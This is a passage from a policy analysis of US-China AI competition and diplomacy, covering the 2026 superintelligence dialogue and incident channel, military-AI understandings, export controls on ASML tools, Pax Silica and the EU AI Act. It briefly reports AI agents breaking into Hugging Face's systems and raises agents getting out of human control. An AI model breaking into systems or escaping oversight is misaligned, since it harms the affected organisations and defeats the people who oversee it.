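The comparison with missile arms control is weaker in other respects. The same chip can train a frontier model or recommend videos, whereas a missile launcher has only one purpose. Unlike a warhead, a trained model is a file that a spy or an employee can copy and send electronically. Private companies also own nearly all the chips, while governments owned the missiles they bargained over.

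The Manhattan Project's secrets leaked despite military security. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, who studied the project, expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak about as fast as the bomb's did, even with similar security. Rivals would then stay close behind, and the leader would have little time for safety research.

The first attempt at nuclear arms control also failed. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead. They conclude that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that does the same. A freeze on chips at present levels would lock in the current leader's advantage.

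The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did much better, but by then each superpower could already destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that there will be a similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see that restraint benefits them all. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war, but the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 without a crisis on that scale.

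## What Washington and Beijing want, and what they have agreed

Models of an AI race assume that two governments each want to be the first to have superintelligence. Trump often talks that way, while Chinese officials mostly avoid the word "race". The difference matters for diplomacy because a government that mainly wants AI in its factories has less to lose from a limit on the most powerful AI systems.

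### What the American government wants

Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Rendall and colleagues. On 20 November 2026, back from his meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, he repeated the line with "SI" in place of "AI", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave CNBC a more practical reason for staying ahead. He said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is to keep American laboratories at the frontier. He overstated the first point, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI.

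Neither man explained what winning would mean. The administration's action plan promises benefits that a country can have to a greater or lesser degree, so they don't define a point at which the race is won. The commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project did define one, but it only advises Congress.

Some Americans want the United States to lead in AI for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use some of it for safety work when the danger grew, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not start a war to prevent this, and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration does.

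Trump's chip policy doesn't look much like a race either. He licensed Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China in return for a fee. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that after Shenzhen he wanted to sell only "older chips" and said he could accept selling none, but worried that China would then make its own.

### What the Chinese government wants

In a 2017 plan, China set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its more recent policies mostly aim to spread the use of AI and avoid depending on other countries for it. The AI Plus programme sets targets for how widely people and companies use AI, but none for reaching superintelligence. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should rely on itself in AI and concentrate on applications. That October the party called for "extraordinary measures"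 to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies, including biomanufacturing.

The Brazilian sociologist Edemilson Paraná argues against the word "race" in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. He accepts that the rivalry is real, but argues that if each side believes any restraint will let the other move ahead, speeding up will seem rational to both. He notes that OpenAI has used competition with China to argue for the infrastructure and policies it wants.

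Paraná's argument suits the Chinese government, though he doesn't speak for it. China is behind in AI and under export controls, so it has an interest in persuading the United States that there is no race to win.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than Paraná. Rendall and colleagues quote him as concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they are trying to persuade.

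Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory.

China's behaviour mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies have published the parameters of many of their best models, which would be strange if China regarded them as decisive weapons. Beijing also blocked most of the H200 chips that Washington had approved. A government that expected superintelligence to settle the competition within two or three years would probably have let them in.

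The best evidence on the other side comes from Alibaba. At a conference in Hangzhou in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described three stages on the way to superintelligence. AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence.

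But Wu runs a cloud business, and predicting that everyone will need enormous amounts of AI helps sell its services. Alibaba originally pledged $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while the five largest American technology companies are projected to invest an average of about $153 billion each in 2026. Alibaba's lower spending makes it harder to believe that it will reach superintelligence first, though it doesn't prove a lack of ambition, since Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they want.

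On the public evidence, the United States and China are competing over chips, markets and military technology, and several companies in both countries want to build superintelligence. There is much less evidence that China's government has made superintelligence a national goal. It could have a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues warn that it may feel compelled to race if it thinks the United States already is.

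This affects which game the two governments are playing. In the worked example, a state is no longer tempted to break a joint pause once the gap between defeat and catastrophe is about twice the gap between victory and defeat. If Beijing thinks coming first is only slightly better than coming second, it will easily meet that condition. But Washington would still race if it mistakenly thought Beijing was determined to win.

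### What they agreed before September 2026

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to them the previous November. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting included the same point. The two leaders didn't say what human control required or how either country could check that the other was maintaining it. On a loose reading, a president would still be in control if he or she had only two minutes to approve a launch that an AI system recommended.

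The promise was easy for Washington, which had already made it on its own in 2022, but it could still be useful. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, the "dead hand", to launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. They think automation might appeal to weaker nuclear states that are falling behind.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

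### The September dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider economic talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called the New York discussion the two countries' first AI dialogue, although they had already held one in Geneva. It also noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

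On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next meeting of the dialogue is due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that some had compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to CBS News.

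China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel. It did not adopt the American name for the technology, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. According to Paraná's article, China says the presidents also agreed that their countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". Beijing can quote that phrase whenever Washington tightens its chip controls, as it did in November.

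Neither government has explained when it would use the channel. Bessent had mentioned AI agents that get out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab 48. But the White House didn't specify which incidents count or which agencies would respond. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, U.S. officials would have to decide whether to call, and Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe their explanation.

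On 10 November Bessent described more ambitious plans for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Coverage of the Shenzhen summit nine days later reported no such exchange.

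### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Bessent reported that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI, but no written statement from the talks includes it. His wording, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leaves its scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without a person approving the shot, would break the first rule but probably not the second.

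According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". China's foreign ministry didn't mention any limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech-language report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Chinese account doesn't contradict Bessent's, but it would give Washington little basis for complaint if China later used an autonomous weapon.

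A strict rule would also have to define involvement, since a commander might approve a whole operation or each strike in it. If a system proposes sixty targets an hour, one officer who has to approve them all has a minute for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

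Both armies could probably accept a loose rule without changing anything. Pentagon policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve every shot. In 2018 China supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that a weapon someone could switch off wouldn't count. Five days after the September summit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, as Frudd reports.

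Trump also announced after Shenzhen that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reported that he gave no details or timetable.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond holding the talks | Separate statements |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written summaries |
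| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold talks on AI | China's foreign ministry |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | Both governments' written statements |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Unspecified "joint guardrails" | Trump's spoken account |

### What is planned for Miami

Trump and Xi's next chance to put some of this in writing is the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. The summit is on 14 and 15 December, and Trump says Xi will attend (AiF, 2026, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, in Russian). In July, sources told the South China Morning Post that the United States had removed much of the substance from the G20's agenda, leaving the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami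 perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*).

Most of the unfinished business that officials have described concerns trade. The presidents still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and decide what happens to their tariff truce, according to AsiaOne. George Chen, a consultant quoted in Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks both sides may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade. The guardrails could be ready by then, but there is no public draft or announced round of negotiations to suggest that they will be.

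### Calls to slow down

Many people in the AI industry want the governments to go much further. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 12 September 2026, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators don't slow a company down much, but a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors.

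The industry isn't united, despite the 1,300 signatures on the letter about an international slowdown. In August Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had stressed the importance of policies that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", quoted by Rendall and colleagues. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared Wang's essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

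Trump rejected the idea within two days of Amodei's essay. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Axios reported. On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to AP. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd). He seems willing to accept rules as long as they don't cost American companies much. He told Fox he wouldn't support regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

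Beijing hasn't offered to slow down either. Observers expected the presidents to discuss the pace of AI development and safeguards against misuse of open-weight models at the September summit, according to a Korean-language preview (정, 2026, *트럼프·시진핑, 정상회담서 AI·관세 의제*). The AI measures the governments announced cover neither subject. Chinese leaders tend to describe safety as a way to develop faster. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared it to the brakes on a car, which let the driver accelerate with confidence.

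Scientists from both countries have gone further in unofficial talks. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a network of such meetings at universities and think tanks. At one in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, but neither government has adopted that limit.

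### Why they agree on warnings and not on limits

Joseph Grieco's point about relative gains helps explain these choices. If a warning channel is worth the same to both countries, neither gains on the other, so they can accept it however much they distrust each other. A limit on capability would probably benefit one side more, with a freeze on computing power favoring the United States and a pause in training favoring China.

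A warning channel also needs no inspectors. A government that never receives a call can't be sure that nothing happened, but it is no worse off than it was without the channel. A limit on training is riskier, because a government that obeyed it while its rival secretly cheated could fall behind permanently.

Leaders also have their own reasons to want humans in command. The Chinese Communist Party has always insisted on controlling the army, and Xi is unlikely to want a machine to start a war without him, nor would an American president. But a strict rule requiring human control could put a military at a disadvantage, because weapons that wait for approval may lose to weapons that don't. The governments have avoided this problem by leaving the rule vague.

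Even a warning channel may be hard to use. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A government that reports a dangerous AI incident has to admit that one of its companies lost control of a system, and may reveal what that system can do.

Sharing test methods, as Bessent proposed, would require more trust than a hotline but less than a cap on training. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed where other agreements fail, because it would make the first country to build superintelligence more likely to know how to control it. But a test that finds a model's most dangerous abilities also shows how capable it is. The two governments could share the test questions but not their models' answers, though each would have to take the other's word for the results.

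## What other states hold, and what they can do with it

The United States and China can negotiate about AI without including other states, but American companies need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory to make their best chips. Other middle powers have money, electricity, engineers or customers, but none has a company at the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train their own general-purpose models, though with less computing power than the leaders use.

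*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI.

The table's Gulf figures come from Woodward and Rogoyski. The figures for Europe's share and the planned data centres come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future. Many of the announced sites may never open.

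| Country | Main asset | Size | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | ASML expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026 | The machines contain American parts |
| Taiwan | Chip factories | About 90% of the most advanced chips | Depends on the US for its defence |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | About four-fifths of world supply | Its firms' Chinese factories need US licences for equipment |
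| Japan | Chipmaking tools and chemicals | About 90% of light-sensitive chip coatings | Faces the same US pressure as the Netherlands |
| UAE | Capital and energy | About $148 billion invested since early 2024 | Needs US licences for chips |
| Saudi Arabia | Capital and energy | Over $100 billion planned | Needs US licences for chips |
| EU, including France | Market, Mistral | About 5% of AI compute, for Europe as a whole | Industrial electricity costs about twice the US price |
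| United Kingdom | Researchers, AI testing | About £66 million a year for its AI Security Institute | Google owns its leading laboratory |
| India | Market, engineers | 5 gigawatts of data centres announced | Foreign capital and chips |
| Canada | Researchers, Cohere | 3.6 gigawatts announced | Many of its best researchers work for US firms |
| Israel | Chip designers | About 5,000 Nvidia employees | Nvidia owns their designs |
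| Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil | Data-centre sites | 2.5 gigawatts announced in Brazil alone | Foreign owners and tenants |

### The Dutch lithography decisions

In 2019 ASML was about to make its first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, but the Dutch government withdrew the export licence after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026). Chinese chipmakers bought deep ultraviolet machines instead. In June 2023, again under American pressure, the Dutch government decided to restrict exports of the best of those too. The US government also brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*.

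That October the US government unilaterally restricted two older ASML models because, it argued, they contained some American parts, as XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* reports. For almost a year ASML needed Washington's permission to ship certain Dutch machines to China. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained control over licensing by adopting the US restriction as its own licence requirement for both models, and ASML (2024) announced that it would apply to the Dutch authorities instead.

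The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they refused, the US government could extend its foreign direct product rule to any machine with even one American component.

The main dispute is about maintenance. American toolmakers can't service machines in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. More than 300 ASML machines are running in China. Without ASML's engineers, the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

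The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November. "We will not simply be told what to do," its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, according to Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. But American lawmakers were considering adding the bill to December's defence legislation, and the Dutch could only ask the Trump administration not to enforce it.

The Netherlands has little room to act alone. An ASML division in San Diego builds the light source for the company's extreme ultraviolet chip machines, and the US government could stop the division from shipping it. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for much of its defence, so a quarrel over chip machines can become a quarrel over NATO or Ukraine.

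ASML also loses sales when the Dutch government cuts off a customer. China provided 33% of the company's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or nearly €11 billion. ASML expects that share to be 20% in 2026, which would be about €9 billion. Europe accounts for less than 1%, Casteels reports, so nearly any customer the Dutch government might cut off is a large foreign one. Estimates of the MATCH Act's cost vary a lot. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the service revenue at stake at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, but the total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

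China can retaliate as well. The Dutch government (2026) told parliament that China issued a decree this year that lets it act against foreign organisations that help carry out other countries' extraterritorial laws, so ASML might have to break either American or Chinese law. The Netherlands had already faced Chinese retaliation in autumn 2025, after it took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, European carmakers ran short of basic chips, and the Dutch suspended their order after seven weeks.

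Still, the Dutch have benefited from their position. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of deep ultraviolet machines between 2024 and early 2026, and ASML has kept servicing machines in China for years after American toolmakers had to stop. A supplier can evidently delay its ally's policy for a long time, but adopting the opposite policy is much harder. Umair Ghori of Bond University argues that softening Dutch controls would shift the balance of leverage overnight. But Washington could respond by claiming control over the machines itself, and China might get very few more of them.

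### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

Taiwan tried using its chips as leverage against a weaker country, South Africa, in September 2025. After South Africa downgraded Taiwan's office there, the Taiwanese government announced limits on chip exports to the country, then suspended them within days when South Africa asked for talks. Taiwan could hardly threaten the United States in this way, because it buys most of its weapons there and North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue.

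South Korea has similar problems. Samsung and SK Hynix operate large memory factories in China, and the US government decides what equipment they may bring in. If South Korea withheld high-bandwidth memory from American buyers, the American company Micron would have a strong reason to expand. Micron couldn't replace the Korean supply quickly, but South Korea also relies on the United States, which has about 28,500 troops there, to help defend it against nuclear-armed North Korea.

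Japan would face the same 150-day deadline as the Netherlands. It has tried to reduce its dependence by funding a limited set of domestic models and computers, while its companies still sell into the global supply chain. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Japan and the UAE account for more than two-thirds of the money that governments outside the two producer countries have disclosed for national AI programmes.

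### Aligning with Washington: the Gulf

A state without a chokepoint can offer loyalty and money. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 builds it, and American companies help run it. In return, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own.

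The United States approves chip sales in instalments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. With cooling, 35,000 of these chips draw roughly 80 megawatts, less than 2% of what the Abu Dhabi campus is meant to use. Instalments suit the United States because it can check how its partners behave before it approves more.

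The UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, in January 2026. Its minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, expected membership to speed up American reviews of Emirati investments and give access to scarce technology "in a very structured way", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). Saudi Arabia was then in early talks to join. Even as a partner, the UAE was among the countries that Trump threatened that same week with 25% tariffs for trading with Iran, Varghese's *Major move* notes.

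The war with Iran then exposed a danger that export licences don't address, when Iran aimed drones at data centres. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists such attacks among the ways to weaken an adversary's AI. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz also stopped for several weeks, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In April, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis there probably wouldn't derail growth in the world's computing power, but could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. At Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of nearly $40 billion per gigawatt, the finished Abu Dhabi campus would hold close to $200 billion of equipment, all within range of Iranian drones.

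Alignment also doesn't guarantee a state continued access to American models, as became clear in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from its two newest models, and the first order made no exception for allies. Some trusted partners regained access to one model after two weeks. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. A close partner can obtain chips, which keep working once they are in its own data centres, but it can still lose access to a model that runs on an American company's servers.

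### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica began with seven signatories in December 2025 and had 25 by August 2026 (Kertai, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). The EU joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan endorsed the group without signing, and Indonesia, which has much of the world's nickel, stayed out. The declaration isn't binding like a treaty, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

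On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection and planned five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and security. The declaration lets signatories use terms differently, and a footnote explains that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. The other signatories include Japan, South Korea, India, Israel, the UAE and the United Kingdom, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, the home countries of ASML and TSMC.

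Members join Pax Silica for different reasons. India signed in February and said it rejected "weaponised dependency", according to NewKerala's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Declaration*. The Philippines wants factories and plans a 1,620-hectare industrial hub north of Manila, the first any member would develop, but critics fear it will displace farmers and fishing communities, as *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports.

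The group could help by sharing information about smugglers or paying for a second supplier of some mineral. But it gives members little power over the United States, because the San Francisco text does not oblige Washington to keep supplying them.

### Pooling resources

The EU is trying to build AI data centres that its members couldn't afford individually. In February 2025 the Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion. Part of the money is for four or five "gigafactories", shared data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five of them together would have fewer chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. European researchers and companies would get large machines under European law, but they would still import the chips. Europe 2031 forecasts that the continent will have slightly more than 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031, about the same share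 as now.

Private European money is also scarce by American standards. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, which became its largest shareholder. Anthropic raised about forty times as much from its share sale in November 2026.

Some politicians want a wider coalition. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together or have the great powers decide for them. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will host about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031 and all the other middle powers about 11%, which together is roughly China's share. But American companies would own much of this compute, and the coalition's members would compete with each other for chips. In Europe 2031's more hopeful scenario, where Europe triples its share, some of the extra chips would otherwise have gone to the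 UAE or Saudi Arabia.

A coalition might do better at denying technology than at building it, because its members would need to cover every step of the supply chain to build a frontier system but hold only a single chokepoint to stop one. The other members could compensate whoever held that chokepoint. For example, replacing all of ASML's Chinese sales for a year would cost the EU about €20 per resident, which is affordable. The coalition couldn't as easily replace American protection for Taiwan or South Korea, so money alone probably wouldn't persuade either of them to defy Washington.

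The members also have to trust each other. EU law leaves export controls to national governments, and Casteels notes that the US prefers to deal with one government at a time. In 2023 the Netherlands got little support from the larger EU states. It may get more now. Sjoerdsma says the Dutch and the EU would consider a joint response to the MATCH Act, possibly including countermeasures.

### Building a smaller system

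A state can also build a weaker model that it controls itself. In April 2025 the Indian government chose the start-up Sarvam to develop a national model and gave it subsidised use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months. If Sarvam used them all continuously, they could perform more than four times the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sarvam's largest model, presented in February 2026, works in Indian languages that foreign developers often neglect, but it isn't near the frontier. India seems to lack experienced teams and good data as much as it lacks chips.

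A country content to be two years behind the leader needs about an eighth as much computing power as the leader did, because the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Most countries don't have to train a model at all. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million. Running models for government and essential services on domestic computers, where nobody abroad can switch them off, would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

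An older open model would handle translation or routine software repairs well enough, but defending a power grid against an attacker with a newer model would be harder. The best open models are Chinese, and in July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of model weights and enough chips to run them.

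They compare this to satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. But a navigation satellite stays useful for more than ten years, while a frontier model is outdated within one. Many "sovereign" projects also keep the dependence they were meant to end. About 70% of the projects in an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

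### Skilled people and rented land

A country gains influence from its researchers only while they stay and work for an employer it can direct. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students in Toronto built the image-recognition system that set off the present AI boom, and Google hired all three the next year. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but controlled by a company in California. Israeli engineers design much of the equipment that connects Nvidia's chips. Erez Askal, who runs Israel's national AI directorate, calls his country's approach "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. In practice, this means relying on alliances rather than trying to do everything at home.

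Britain has put its experts to better use in its AI Security Institute, which tests American models, sometimes before release. In July 2026, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. Other governments can use such results without doing the tests themselves. But the institute depends on American companies for early access, which they could withdraw.

Data-centre hosts have less influence. Singapore is so short of land and power that it stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and many developers went across the border to Malaysia. Brazil has plenty of renewable electricity, and TikTok is building a large data centre there. A host gains tax revenue and some jobs. It could seize the chips in a crisis, but it would then lose access to repairs and new chips. But it can find out who is using the chips it hosts. American officials need Malaysia's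 help to do that, so Malaysia could ask for something in return.

### Russia

Russia has shown that an army can use AI in war without a frontier model. A drone that must recognise a vehicle after its radio link fails needs only a small image-recognition program and a cheap processor. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia Jetson module in a Russian attack drone. Sanctions forbid selling these modules to Russia, but factories and robot makers buy them in large numbers, and resellers can easily divert a few thousand.

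Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and the internet company Yandex both make chatbots, but neither trains models near the frontier. Western sanctions keep out large shipments of advanced chips, Huawei has few to spare, and many engineers left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The MATCH Act would also tighten controls on chipmaking machines for Russia, according to ministers' answers published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Some Russian companies build on Chinese open-weight models instead of training their own.

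Russia can't build frontier AI or keep others from getting it, but it has thousands of nuclear weapons and is fighting a war with increasingly autonomous drones. Russia was not party to the understanding on military AI that Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

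## How states come to write the international rules

In July 2026 Russia helped found a Chinese-led organisation for governing AI. A state can spread its preferences through such an organisation. It can also close its market to companies that disobey its laws, export technology that already fits those laws, attach conditions to chip sales, or win votes on technical standards.

### Access to the European market

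The AI Act applies to any developer with European customers. A company may obey it everywhere if that costs less than making a separate version for Europe, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". The European Commission claims on its *AI Act* web page that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

The Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. Training the hypothetical trillion-parameter model in the first section would take twelve times that many calculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would fall below the threshold, by Epoch AI's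 estimate, but the Commission can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, test these models, order changes and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, the maximum would be almost $2 billion at its July rate of revenue.

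The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some recipients had to explain how they secure their models and how they let outsiders evaluate them. More than 30 other companies hadn't published summaries of their training data and had to supply them. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

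In late November the Commission was still gathering answers. It will have trouble checking them, because the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to Uuk, campaigners and researchers complained in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

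The EU has also postponed part of the law through amendments that took effect in July 2026. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to August 2028. The delays don't cover the duties on general-purpose models. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

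A large fine could bring American retaliation. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Companies extend some European rules to the rest of the world but not others. Apple put the EU's standard charging port on iPhones everywhere in 2023, because making two kinds of phone would have been inconvenient. But when the EU forced it to allow rival app stores in 2024, Apple at first allowed them only in Europe, because it could restrict them by region with software.

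If the EU requires companies to test AI models for dangerous abilities, users everywhere benefit, because few companies would train a separate model for Europe. But a company can easily label AI-generated pictures only for European users, or delay a release there. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-reading Llama models from users in the EU.

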